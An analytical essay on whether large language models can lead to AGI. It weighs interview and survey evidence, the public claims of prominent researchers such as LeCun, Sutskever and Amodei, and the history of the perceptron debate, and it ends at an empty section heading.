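AI research is done largely on computers, and software can check much of it automatically, for example by testing whether a program runs or whether a model's test score has gone up. Partly for that reason, Field expects AI to improve faster at this work than at work in other disciplines. A researcher could therefore see a clear path to automating AI research but not to automating a trial lawyer's work.

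Under the looser definitions, AGI only has to match the median person at most cognitive tasks. The median person has never had an idea that changed the direction of machine learning, so the doctoral student's objection would not rule out AGI in this sense.

A clear path is also compatible with the insufficiency claim. The professor's automated search would change the training methods as well as the amount of computing power, so it would be more than scaling in the strict sense. Its result could even fit the replacement claim, if agents built on LLMs automated AI research and then invented a very different system that became the first AGI. LLMs would play little part in that system, but it would be odd to call them a dead end when agents built on them had invented it.

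The count of 12 out of 21 is weak evidence about researchers in general. Even if the 21 had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35 to 75 percent. Field makes no claim about consensus. The interviews also took place before AI produced large batches of new mathematics in 2026, which may have changed some opinions about whether models can have original ideas.

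### How firm the split is

The contrast between companies and universities is based on interviews with six people in one group and seven in the other. If it holds more widely, the AAAI survey's 76 percent figure partly reflects the fact that most of its respondents were academics, and reweighting the responses by employer could change that figure.

Larger studies have found less difference between groups of experts. On LEAP's early questions, 32 of 408 comparisons between such groups (7.8 percent) showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. But most of LEAP's industry group worked outside the leading AI companies.

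*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) did better on this point by randomly sampling research and engineering staff at companies that develop or apply frontier models. It found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. But the final sample had only 27 people from industry, and the academic comparison group consisted of 69 economists. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3 percent) completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Both studies asked mainly about the pace and effects of AI, and people who agree on those could still disagree about which methods will work.

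Some academics, as well as people at AI companies, take automated AI research seriously. The professors Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The paper considers what would happen if AI automated its own development, so co-writing it doesn't commit anyone to thinking that the path is clear.

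### Possible reasons for the split

Field's interviewees suggested that company researchers have seen progress firsthand, that companies have reasons to exaggerate, and that people who believe in the technology choose to work at these companies. Academics may also be attached to rival methods.

The first of these explanations has some support. One participant said that people inside the labs remember the objections of two and four years earlier and have watched them turn out to be wrong. If outsiders lack this experience, they should tend to underestimate progress, and LEAP's forecasts suggest that they do. GPT-5.2, which reached the panel's 2030 forecast for a hard programming test years early, also scored more than twice the 14 percent that the median expert had predicted for 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. (A reader's comment pointed out that the test set had 15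 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.)

The next spring, the median expert on the panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. These medians combine company staff with everyone else, so they can't show that insiders forecast better.

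Outsiders should also change their minds as results become public, but LEAP's participants did so only slowly. Among the experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact on society both in 2025 and nine months later, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer on the ten-level scale, while 15 percent moved up and 11 percent moved down by more than one level. This is weak evidence, because opinions about social impact are only a rough stand-in for opinions about method. But private knowledge also doesn't stay private for long. According to Field, OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before the public knew of GPT-4. A head start of that length could explain why insiders change their minds earlier, but not a disagreement that lasts for years.

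Financial interests could produce a more lasting difference. Several sceptical interviewees pointed out that AI companies answer to investors and gain from overpromising. The interviews were anonymous, so participants had little reason to promote their employers, but financial interests can also influence what people sincerely believe.

Their public statements are harder to explain by money alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Staff who cared only about their company's value would have little reason to ask for this. But a warning that a product may become too powerful also makes the product sound impressive, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The text, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee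 Open Letter*, attributes to the companies the belief that they "could be close to automating AI research", so a signature doesn't prove that the employee shares this belief. The people who chose to sign may also not be typical of their colleagues.

A comparison between countries also suggests that money isn't the whole explanation. A professor in China told Field that AI companies there focus on practical applications and that people in China tend to think an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, is impossible or years away. Those companies also want to make money, so if the professor is right, a commercial stake doesn't by itself make people expect AI to automate its own development, and the culture of Silicon Valley may matter more.

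Academics also have careers to protect. One interviewee said that discussing such scenarios at a university could cost researchers their funding, and another said that colleagues might deride them as crackpots. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. These pressures could make academics sound more doubtful than they are. However, the interviewees were describing what other people think, which the NLP researchers surveyed in 2022 had judged badly.

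Selection could make opinion at AI companies and universities diverge without either group being better informed or dishonest. If researchers who believe in the technology leave universities for AI companies, as some company staff told Field, the two groups will differ even if nobody changes their mind. The company researchers' optimism would then be poor evidence for their view, because the same sorting would occur if they were wrong. Academic opinion would be just as skewed, because the doubters would stay at universities.

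Interviewees attributed academics' caution to decades of unfulfilled promises in AI and to a peer review system that rewards criticism. Attachment to rival methods is the explanation with the least support in these interviews. It may have affected the AAAI results on symbolic AI, but the obstacles named by the sceptics in Field's study, such as memory and creativity, don't favour any particular alternative to LLMs.

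### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The four former frontier researchers are the nearest thing in the study to a test. They have seen unreleased results but no longer draw a salary from the companies, and their views were mixed. Unfortunately, people with doubts may be more likely to leave, and some of those who leave keep their shares. A better test would follow the same researchers as they change jobs, and would show some academics the companies' internal results. The explanations predict different outcomes:

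| Explanation | Researchers before they join a company | Researchers who leave and sell their shares | Academics who see internal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see unreleased results | No more optimistic than their colleagues | Stay optimistic for a while | Become more optimistic |
| Staff have money and careers at stake | No more optimistic than their colleagues | Become less optimistic | Change little |
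| Believers join companies | Already more optimistic | Stay optimistic | Change little |
| Academics favour rival methods | More optimistic if they already work on LLMs | Change little | Change only if they have no rival method |

Several explanations may be true at once, so real results would probably be less clear-cut than those in the table. The last column assumes internal results are encouraging. If they were disappointing, well-informed academics would become more sceptical, and the optimism of company staff would need another explanation.

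Proposals for tracking AI research already cover some of the information needed to tell whether company staff are better informed than academics or are repeating their employers' hype. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates indicators of progress inside companies from public benchmarks. Company staff and academics could also make forecasts about the same unreleased models and have an outside body score them. If staff are better informed, their forecasts should be more accurate, but if they are repeating hype, they should regularly predict more progress than occurs.

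## What prominent researchers have said in public

Field's interviewees spoke anonymously, but press reports of a consensus against LLMs rely more on a few famous people who speak under their own names, above all Yann LeCun. LeCun won a Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist. He left to found AMI Labs, which he chairs and which builds world models as an alternative to LLMs. Unlike most critics of LLMs, LeCun clearly endorses the replacement claim and supports it with arithmetic.

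### LeCun's comparison with a small child

LeCun has compared language models with young children for several years. A recent version comes from an interview clip that circulated on X in November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 described in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The argument has six steps:

1. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet.
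2. A token takes up about 3 bytes, so the text comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes. LeCun rounds this to 100.
3. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day.
4. The optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain. Over 16,000 hours that makes 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes, or about 115 terabytes.
5. Text covers only a narrow and abstract part of what people know. It leaves out most of what a child learns about objects, space, and cause and effect by watching the world.
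6. Training on text alone will therefore never produce human-level AI.

On these figures, the child has received between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much data as the model, and LeCun treats the two amounts as roughly equal. In early 2024, he assumed that the optic nerves carried about 20 megabytes a second, ten times his present figure, and concluded that a four-year-old had seen about 50 times as much data as the largest LLMs. The rate at which the eyes send data to the brain is evidently uncertain enough to turn the child's huge lead into near equality.

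If the amounts are about equal, the arithmetic alone can't support the conclusion. An optimist could even find it encouraging that LLMs already get as much data as a child does. The argument depends on the fifth step, which is about what the data contain.

### Replies to the comparison

One reply is that raw bytes are a poor measure of useful information. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's reckoning. At 3 bytes per token, that equals 2.4 billion tokens, or about 24,000 long books, but the child learns almost nothing. Ordinary vision is more varied, but most of what we see at one moment is still nearly identical to what we saw a moment before.

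LeCun has answered that repetition is useful, because a network learns by predicting one part of its input from another and can only do so where the parts are related. This is true up to a point, but a network learns nothing from a blank wall, which is perfectly predictable. The usefulness of data depends on how much there is to discover in it, and nobody knows how to measure that for text or for vision.

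People who are blind from birth receive no images and still develop human intelligence, so 115 terabytes of vision can't be necessary. But they do touch things, hear them and move among them, so their case weakens the argument from byte counts more than the idea that intelligence needs physical experience. A child's brain also starts with a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A fair comparison might have to include that history, which would put the model further behind, though nobody can measure it in terabytes.

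The conclusion also concerns models that learn only from text, and the leading models now train on images and video as well. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that LeCun acknowledged this in Seoul, where he told an audience that LLMs are good at capturing the knowledge in text, images and video but have no reliable understanding of physical cause and effect. Video is also plentiful. By a commonly quoted estimate, people upload 500 hours to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in about half an hour. Genewein and colleagues add that models may be able to get around a shortage of good data by learning from their own interactions, in simulations and in the real world. The comparison with a child is therefore a good argument for using more than text, which developers already do, but a weaker one for abandoning LLMs.

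### Why LeCun wants a different kind of prediction

LeCun has another objection, which training on more video would not resolve. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is practical because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A video camera on a moving car could record a practically unlimited number of next frames, which differ in how each leaf moves and how the light falls on each puddle. Most of these details are impossible to predict and don't affect how anyone should drive. A second article on the Chinese site, IT之家's *AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), reports LeCun's view that predicting the next word works well for tasks with predictable sequences, but that most information in the real world is much harder to predict than language.

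His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what will happen and ignores the detail. In simplified form, one network turns the present scene *x* into a list of numbers, *s(x)*, and does the same for the later scene *y*. A second network receives *s(x)* and an action *a*, and tries to predict *s(y)*. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the real summary:

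error = ‖ predictor(*s(x)*, *a*) − *s(y)* ‖²

The summary can leave out the leaves and keep the position of the other cars. Designers have to prevent the network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero and the system useless. A working system can plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and picking the sequence whose result comes closest to a goal. Meta's researchers built versions of JEPA out of transformers, so LeCun's position doesn't imply the architecture claim.

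LeCun points to robots and cars as evidence that today's methods fall short. Jo quotes his comparison between AI that can prove theorems and pass professional exams and robots that still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training. In the Chinese report, LeCun adds that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere under all conditions. These examples show a real gap, but they don't show that world models will close it, because no system built on JEPA does household chores at a ten-year-old's level either. LLMs can also plan to some extent by writing out possible steps and checking them before acting, and the dispute is partly about how far such planning can go.

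### What LeCun granted in October 2026

At the Seoul event on 12 October 2026, LeCun accepted that the method behind LLMs does very well at programming and mathematics. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said the same day that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

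Mathematics and code are major exceptions. AI had just produced a large batch of new mathematical results, and a proof of an open problem can't be a reproduction of existing knowledge. LeCun explains the exceptions by saying that both fields consist of predictable sequences. Another explanation is that computers can check the answers in both, so reinforcement learning can take a model far beyond the human examples. If LeCun is right, LLMs should keep failing at tasks that involve the physical world, however good the feedback. If automatic checking is what matters, they should improve at any task once someone finds a reliable way to score the results, possibly including some robotics in simulation.

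The concession is compatible with the replacement claim, but it rules out counting LeCun among those who think LLMs have stopped improving or have no use. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he made the same distinction at a conference in Paris in July 2026, saying that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

LeCun has money at stake in this. Dina reports that his company, AMI, raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, and Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that LeCun is selling the alternative to the AI companies for which he predicts a "big bubble explosion". That prediction concerned prices, because he thought the companies would have to charge more to survive, which could be true even if their technology eventually led to AGI. His technical views are older than his company. He published the JEPA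 proposal in 2022, when he worked for Meta and had no start-up to promote, so the investment can't explain why he came to hold those views, though it may make them harder to give up.

### Sutton, Marcus and Chollet

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, also wants to start from something other than LLMs. *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines* (2025), an online digest, summarises his argument that LLMs have no model of the world, don't keep learning and don't really pursue goals, because they are trained to predict the next token. An LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, but Sutton thinks an intelligent system has to learn what will happen when it acts, and that it can learn this only by acting and observing the consequences.

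This objection applies less to reasoning models, since reinforcement learning rewards them for results. But their training normally stops when the developer releases them, and Sutton wants a system that keeps learning throughout its life. He has sketched a research programme for this, the Alberta Plan, and works on it in Alberta and at the start-up Keen Technologies.

A researcher can oppose LLMs and still support scaling, as Sutton does. His best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argued that general methods that use growing computing power have always beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Supporters of LLMs often cite it. Sutton objects that LLMs depend on human knowledge in the form of text, and he would rather scale up a method that learns from experience.

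Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic AI. In a keynote at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, he called LLMs "deeply flawed imitators" that benefit from people's tendency to see a mind in any program that talks. R&D World's report on the speech adds that he thinks society is making a trillion-dollar bet that AGI is close. Marcus built an AI company and sold it to Uber. Since then his public reputation has rested largely on criticism of LLMs, which gives him some stake in the debate.

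It is less clear whether Marcus holds the replacement claim. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, while Marcus expects it to combine insights from deep learning with something else. An LLM could be part of such a combination. Marcus would hold the replacement claim if the LLM were a minor part, but only the insufficiency claim if it were the main component.

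François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By this definition, a model that does well at a thousand tasks after training on millions of examples of each would be skilled but not especially intelligent, and LLMs can improve at nearly everything people test them on without becoming much more intelligent. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on program synthesis, in which a neural network guides a search for a short program that solves a new problem. This approach differs from LLMs, though the network that guides the search might well resemble one.

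LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and Chollet agree that LLMs are the wrong basis for AGI, or at least an inadequate one, but they disagree about what should replace them. LeCun favours a system that learns from video by JEPA, which would not need Marcus's symbolic rules, and Sutton would probably object to both. Counting the four as votes for the replacement claim obscures the fact that each rejects much of what the others propose. Their shared doubt may still be correct, since people can recognise a flaw without knowing how to fix it.

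### Sutskever and Hassabis

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview on 25 November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that another age of research was beginning. He thought that even a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what AI can do, and that models needed to generalise from far fewer examples, as people do.

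Many readers understood this as the stagnation claim. *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, a post on the personal blog Bytepawn, summarised Sutskever's view as "the 'age of scaling' is over", with flattening returns. Sutskever then corrected this reading in a post on X, which The Decoder (2025) added to its article on the interview. He wrote that scaling would continue to bring improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. He thus explicitly rejected the stagnation claim and stated the insufficiency claim about as exactly as any prominent researcher has.

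Sutskever won't say publicly what the missing element is, so outsiders can't tell whether he expects to add something to LLMs or replace them. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and has an obvious reason to keep its ideas secret. It also needs investors to believe that new research matters more than the size of a company's data centres, because it can't match the largest companies' spending.

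Demis Hassabis has a stake in the success of LLMs, since Google DeepMind trains one of the leading models. The Decoder reports that he nevertheless thinks scaling LLMs is not enough and that AGI needs further breakthroughs. He has named continual learning, world models, and better reasoning and planning as missing abilities. LeCun lists similar gaps, but Hassabis expects to build on the existing models. A Fortune report on Davos grouped the two men together, but noted that LeCun "went further" and said LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence.

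By May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, according to another article in The Decoder. This is consistent with his "nowhere near" remark in January if he expects several breakthroughs in quick succession. In the same article Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Vinyals's remark suggests that some of the gap between LLMs and AGI persists because researchers have raised their standard as the models have improved.

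### Hinton, Amodei and Altman

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and left Google in 2023, has spoken mostly about timelines and risks. In a post on X that year, which Business Insider quotes in *Here's how far we are from AGI*, he predicted AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Sutskever gave the same range in 2025 for a system that could learn as well as a person. Only Sutskever said that a new idea would be needed, so the range alone doesn't indicate a view on method. Hinton's forecast shows that he takes fairly early AGI seriously, and his co-authorship of the paper on automated AI research shows that he takes rapid self-improvement seriously, but neither establishes whether he thinks LLMs will suffice.

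Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is the most optimistic of the group. He wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that at Davos in January 2026 he predicted models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. He expects models that are good at programming and research to help build successors that are better at both.

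Amodei and LeCun disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Business Insider's summary of Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields and without a physical body. Such a system could exist even if robots still couldn't load a dishwasher. Amodei could therefore be right about a system that does scientific work on computers while LeCun is right about a machine that understands the physical world as a person does. They do conflict over creativity, since LeCun thinks that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI only replays human knowledge.

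This mechanism, like the automated research that Field's interviewees discussed, goes beyond scaling in the strict sense. Someone who expects AGI by this route can accept that new ideas are necessary while denying that people will have to supply them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view", as Fortune reported. OpenAI wrote in its November 2025 statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, that computers can already "converse and think about hard problems". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the clearest claim about method when he told an interviewer that the company's reasoning models gave it "line of sight" to AGI, though he described the decision to concentrate on them as a bet.

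Amodei and Altman both run companies that need very large investments, and predictions of early AGI help to justify them. By October 2026 both had also warned that AI could escape human control, and their warnings had contributed to a debate about slowing its development, which LeCun dismissed in Seoul. Such a warning implies confidence that AI will become very powerful, but it doesn't imply that scaling alone will make it so.

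The table sorts the nine researchers by the claim that best fits their statements.

| Researcher | Statement | Claim that fits best | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence (January 2026) but do well at coding and mathematics (October 2026) | Replacement | Founder and chair of AMI Labs |
| Richard Sutton | LLMs lack goals, a world model and continual learning (2025) | Replacement | Alberta Plan; Keen Technologies |
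| François Chollet | Intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills (2019) | Replacement, less certainly | Co-founder of Ndea |
| Gary Marcus | LLMs are "deeply flawed imitators" (October 2025) | Replacement or insufficiency, depending on the role left for LLMs | Long-standing advocate of symbolic methods |
| Ilya Sutskever | Scaling won't stall, but something important is missing (November 2025) | Insufficiency | Co-founder of Safe Superintelligence |
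| Demis Hassabis | AGI is possible within five years (May 2026) but needs more than scaling | Insufficiency | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years (2023) | None stated | Left Google in 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Nobel-level models in one to two years (January 2026) | Neither replacement nor insufficiency | Head of Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | Systems that point to AGI are coming into view (February 2025) | Neither replacement nor insufficiency | Head of OpenAI |

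None of the nine rests the argument on the transformer, so the architecture claim has no clear supporter here. The stagnation claim has almost no support. Marcus comes closest, having written in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. In 2026, the news site Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon, though its article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* also reported that leading figures consider it a dead end. The two quotations it offers, LeCun's remark that "just" scaling LLMs won't produce human-level AI and Sutskever's division into ages, both express the insufficiency claim.

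### Attempts to summarise the range

In late 2025 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI who worked on its reasoning models, posted a summary on X of what leading researchers say. He thought social media had reduced the debate to caricatures of people who dismiss LLMs as hype and people who think superintelligence is imminent. In his view, researchers such as Hassabis, Chollet, LeCun, Sutskever, Altman and Amodei agree that current methods are probably enough for very large economic and social effects. He thought they also agree that AGI probably needs further research breakthroughs, for example in continual learning or in learning from fewer examples, and that researchers will probably make them within about 20 years.

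The second point, the insufficiency claim, matches the doubts of the AAAI respondents. Brown, who works at OpenAI, presented it as common ground, so it isn't held only by critics. His standard for AGI also seems fairly high. In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he said existing models, with the right software around them, could probably write a thought-provoking novel. Asked whether that would be enough for AGI, he answered "probably not".

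The summary has two weaknesses. Amodei's views don't fit the second point well, unless discoveries made by AI count as breakthroughs. Also, "further breakthroughs" could mean adding memory to an LLM or replacing LLMs altogether, so researchers can agree with the summary and still disagree about whether LLMs are a dead end. Brown acknowledged that researchers disagree about what the breakthroughs will be, a disagreement that is central for LeCun.

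Sarma and colleagues, whose RAND study came out in April 2026, sort expert opinion into three archetypes instead of looking for common ground:

- *Scaling maximalists* expect more computing power, along with AI-assisted research, to produce AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Improvements in algorithms help but matter much less. Amodei is the example.
- *Paradigm shift advocates* think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs substantial work beyond scaling. LeCun is the main example, and Marcus stands at the sceptical end.
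- *Economic sceptics* doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, because of regulation, the slow pace of change inside organisations and the limits of robotics.

The last group answers a different question from the other two. An economist who expected scaled-up LLMs to reach AGI in 2030 and the economy to take another 20 years to adjust would belong to both the first group and the third. Sarma and colleagues recognise this and call economic scepticism a distinct dimension. Only the first two groups are relevant to the dispute over LLMs.

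The second group is too broad to be much help. It includes both someone who would add a better memory to an LLM and LeCun, who would replace the LLM. Marcus fits awkwardly, because the group believes AGI will be reached through deep learning, and Sarma and colleagues describe him as deeply sceptical about how far deep learning can go. LLMs wrote most of the study's first draft, which people then checked and revised. The published text still lists LeCun as chief AI scientist at Meta, though he had left by then. The archetypes describe the debate about dates reasonably well, but a count of the experts in the second group would have the same defect as the AAAI figure, because it would combine the two claims.

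The archetypes also tie method to timing more closely than the individuals do. LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. That puts it around 2034, not far from some forecasts by people who trust LLMs. Alexander makes the general argument that the need for a new paradigm doesn't imply a long wait. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted *t* years can expect to last about as long again. In the version that fits his figures, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is

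P = *s* / (*t* + *s*)

Setting P to one half gives *s* = *t*, and setting it to one quarter gives *s* = *t*/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within three. Alexander dates deep learning to about sixteen years ago, so the median wait for an advance as important as that is about sixteen years, with a one-in-four chance that it comes within about five.

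This method is crude because it extrapolates from a single interval each time. It also predicts when a new idea will appear, and that idea would then take time to develop, as the transformer did before ChatGPT. But it shows that someone can accept the replacement claim and still think AGI could arrive in the 2030s.

### Why famous names can't measure consensus

In the table, six of the nine researchers (67 percent) accept at least the insufficiency claim, and up to four (44 percent) accept the replacement claim. These percentages depend on who is on the list and shouldn't be read as shares of the field. Adding three more people who know LLMs well, Brockman, Vinyals and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, would change them to 58 percent and up to 33 percent. Vinyals accepts the insufficiency claim, and Brockman apparently doesn't. Legg co-wrote the paper by Genewein and colleagues, which describes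 the architecture of a future AGI as "more concrete than ever (but not certain)", and that commits him to neither claim.

The list also depends on whom journalists choose to quote. A reporter who covers AI needs contrast, and an eminent scientist who calls the industry's whole approach mistaken provides it. Fortune built its report from Davos around a "clear contrast" between speakers, and R&D World set Marcus against OpenAI. Suppose that 10 percent of researchers hold the replacement claim and that journalists are ten times as likely to quote one of them as to quote anyone else. Of the researchers quoted, the share who hold the claim would be

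(0.10 × 10) / (0.10 × 10 + 0.90 × 1) = 53 percent

A careful reader of the news would conclude that the field was evenly divided. Journalists also quote the heads of AI companies far more often than their numbers would justify, which can bias coverage in the other direction. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Repeated coverage also skews the public record. LeCun's views appeared in news stories in January, May, June, July, October and November 2026, so someone who counts articles would count him at least six times. Researchers who expect ordinary progress with some new ideas along the way seldom make headlines, and employees of AI companies often can't speak freely about what they know.

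Summaries merge famous critics' different objections into a single claim. The digest that sets out Sutton's argument groups him with Sutskever, LeCun and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and reports that all four acknowledge that the scaling of transformers has reached a plateau. But Sutskever had explicitly denied that progress would stall, and the digest also misreports his forecast of 5 to 20 years as a delay of 5 to 20 years. Karpathy had said that useful agents would take a decade to develop instead of a year, and the evidence cited was that the best agents completed only 2.5 percent of a set of freelance projects.

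## How expert verdicts on AI methods have held up

Long before LeCun and Sutton turned against LLMs, most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, the technique behind every LLM. By the 1980s the field had "firmly decided" that the technique was a dead end, according to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). Critics at that time had a correct mathematical proof, which critics of LLMs lack, but most people drew the wrong conclusion from it.

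### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. It had a grid of input points, called the retina, and a layer of association units, each connected to some of those points. An output unit added up their weighted signals and fired if the sum exceeded a threshold. Training changed only the weights leading to the output unit. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of these weights could perform a classification task, training would produce one after a finite number of corrections.

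For some tasks no such weights exist. The simplest example is "exclusive or", where a unit with two inputs should fire if exactly one of them is on. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *θ*, the unit has to satisfy four conditions:

- Neither input on, so it stays silent: 0 ≤ *θ*
- Only the first on, so it fires: *w*₁ > *θ*
- Only the second on, so it fires: *w*₂ > *θ*
- Both on, so it stays silent: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

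Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology extended this kind of reasoning to whole images in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains two of their main results. One concerns parity, or whether the number of active points on the retina is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine had 400 input points and allowed each association unit at most 40 connections, so it could not compute parity over its whole retina.

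The other result concerns connectedness, or whether all the active points form a single object. Suppose a figure is in two pieces, and each association unit covers an area too small to include both ends of it. A change at the left end would join the pieces, and so would a different change at the right end, but making both changes would leave the figure in two pieces. If the threshold is zero, the perceptron's total for the original figure, *S*, must be zero or less. The left-hand change adds *a* to the total and the right-hand change adds *b*. To classify the joined figures correctly, the perceptron needs *S* + *a* > 0 and *S* + *b* > 0, so *a* and *b* must both be positive. Then *S* + *a* + *b* is also above zero, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as connected.

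Researchers who built neural networks already knew much of this. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive or to illustrate the weakness of single-layer networks, and Rosenblatt published a list of 15 unsolved problems in 1962. They also knew that adding a "hidden" unit between input and output could solve exclusive or. The unit can be set to fire only when both inputs are on and to send the output unit a signal of −2, which cancels the two positive signals. But they had no reliable way to train a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

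### How a proof about one layer became a verdict on neural networks

Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to such networks was "sterile", and called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. In the terms used for LLMs, they proved an insufficiency claim about the single-layer perceptron and added a guess close to a replacement claim.

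Readers treated Minsky and Papert's guess almost as if it were part of the proof. Olazaran gives several reasons why nobody managed to correct them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to signal processing in the mid-1960s, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had left the field when its funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt carried on but couldn't get money for a large machine, and he died in 1971. His colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that perceptron researchers had regarded the single-layer machine as a "temporary handhold", while Minsky and Papert had judged it as the finished structure. Block also pointed out that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, so failing at parity hardly disqualifies a model of human perception.

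By 1976, the rival approach had lost its funding and researchers. That year, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, cited the resulting absence of "specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own hypothesis.

Olazaran argues more generally that the winners of a scientific controversy look technically superior because they have won, and that they win by gathering allies and resources. That seems too strong here. Widrow told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers, and funding alone would not have supplied the algorithm they lacked. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the US Office of Naval Research, thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with 1960s electronics. Olazaran's account is more convincing in explaining how a guess came to be trusted as much as a theorem.

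Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams described in a 1986 paper, was the training method that changed most minds. It measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The method uses units that respond smoothly, because when units simply switch on or off, a small change in a weight usually has no effect on their output.

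Even then, success took another 26 years of growth in computing power. In 2012 Hinton and two students showed that a deep network could beat the best existing systems at recognising images. The pessimists were right in practice for at least 17 years after *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969, and arguably for 43, so a funder at the time who wanted results within a decade would have been right to listen to them.

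Olazaran notes in a later article that researchers rewrote the official history of the debate after neural network research revived. Simplified versions are still common. MIT Technology Review's article says Minsky and Papert proved that two-layer networks could perform "only the most basic functions", which leaves out the limits they had placed on the inputs to each unit. The same article raised the possibility that the field had got nearly everything it could out of backpropagation and that progress might level off. It appeared in September 2017, a few months after Google's researchers published the transformer. Developers have used backpropagation to train every major LLM since.

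### Expert systems, where the doubters were right

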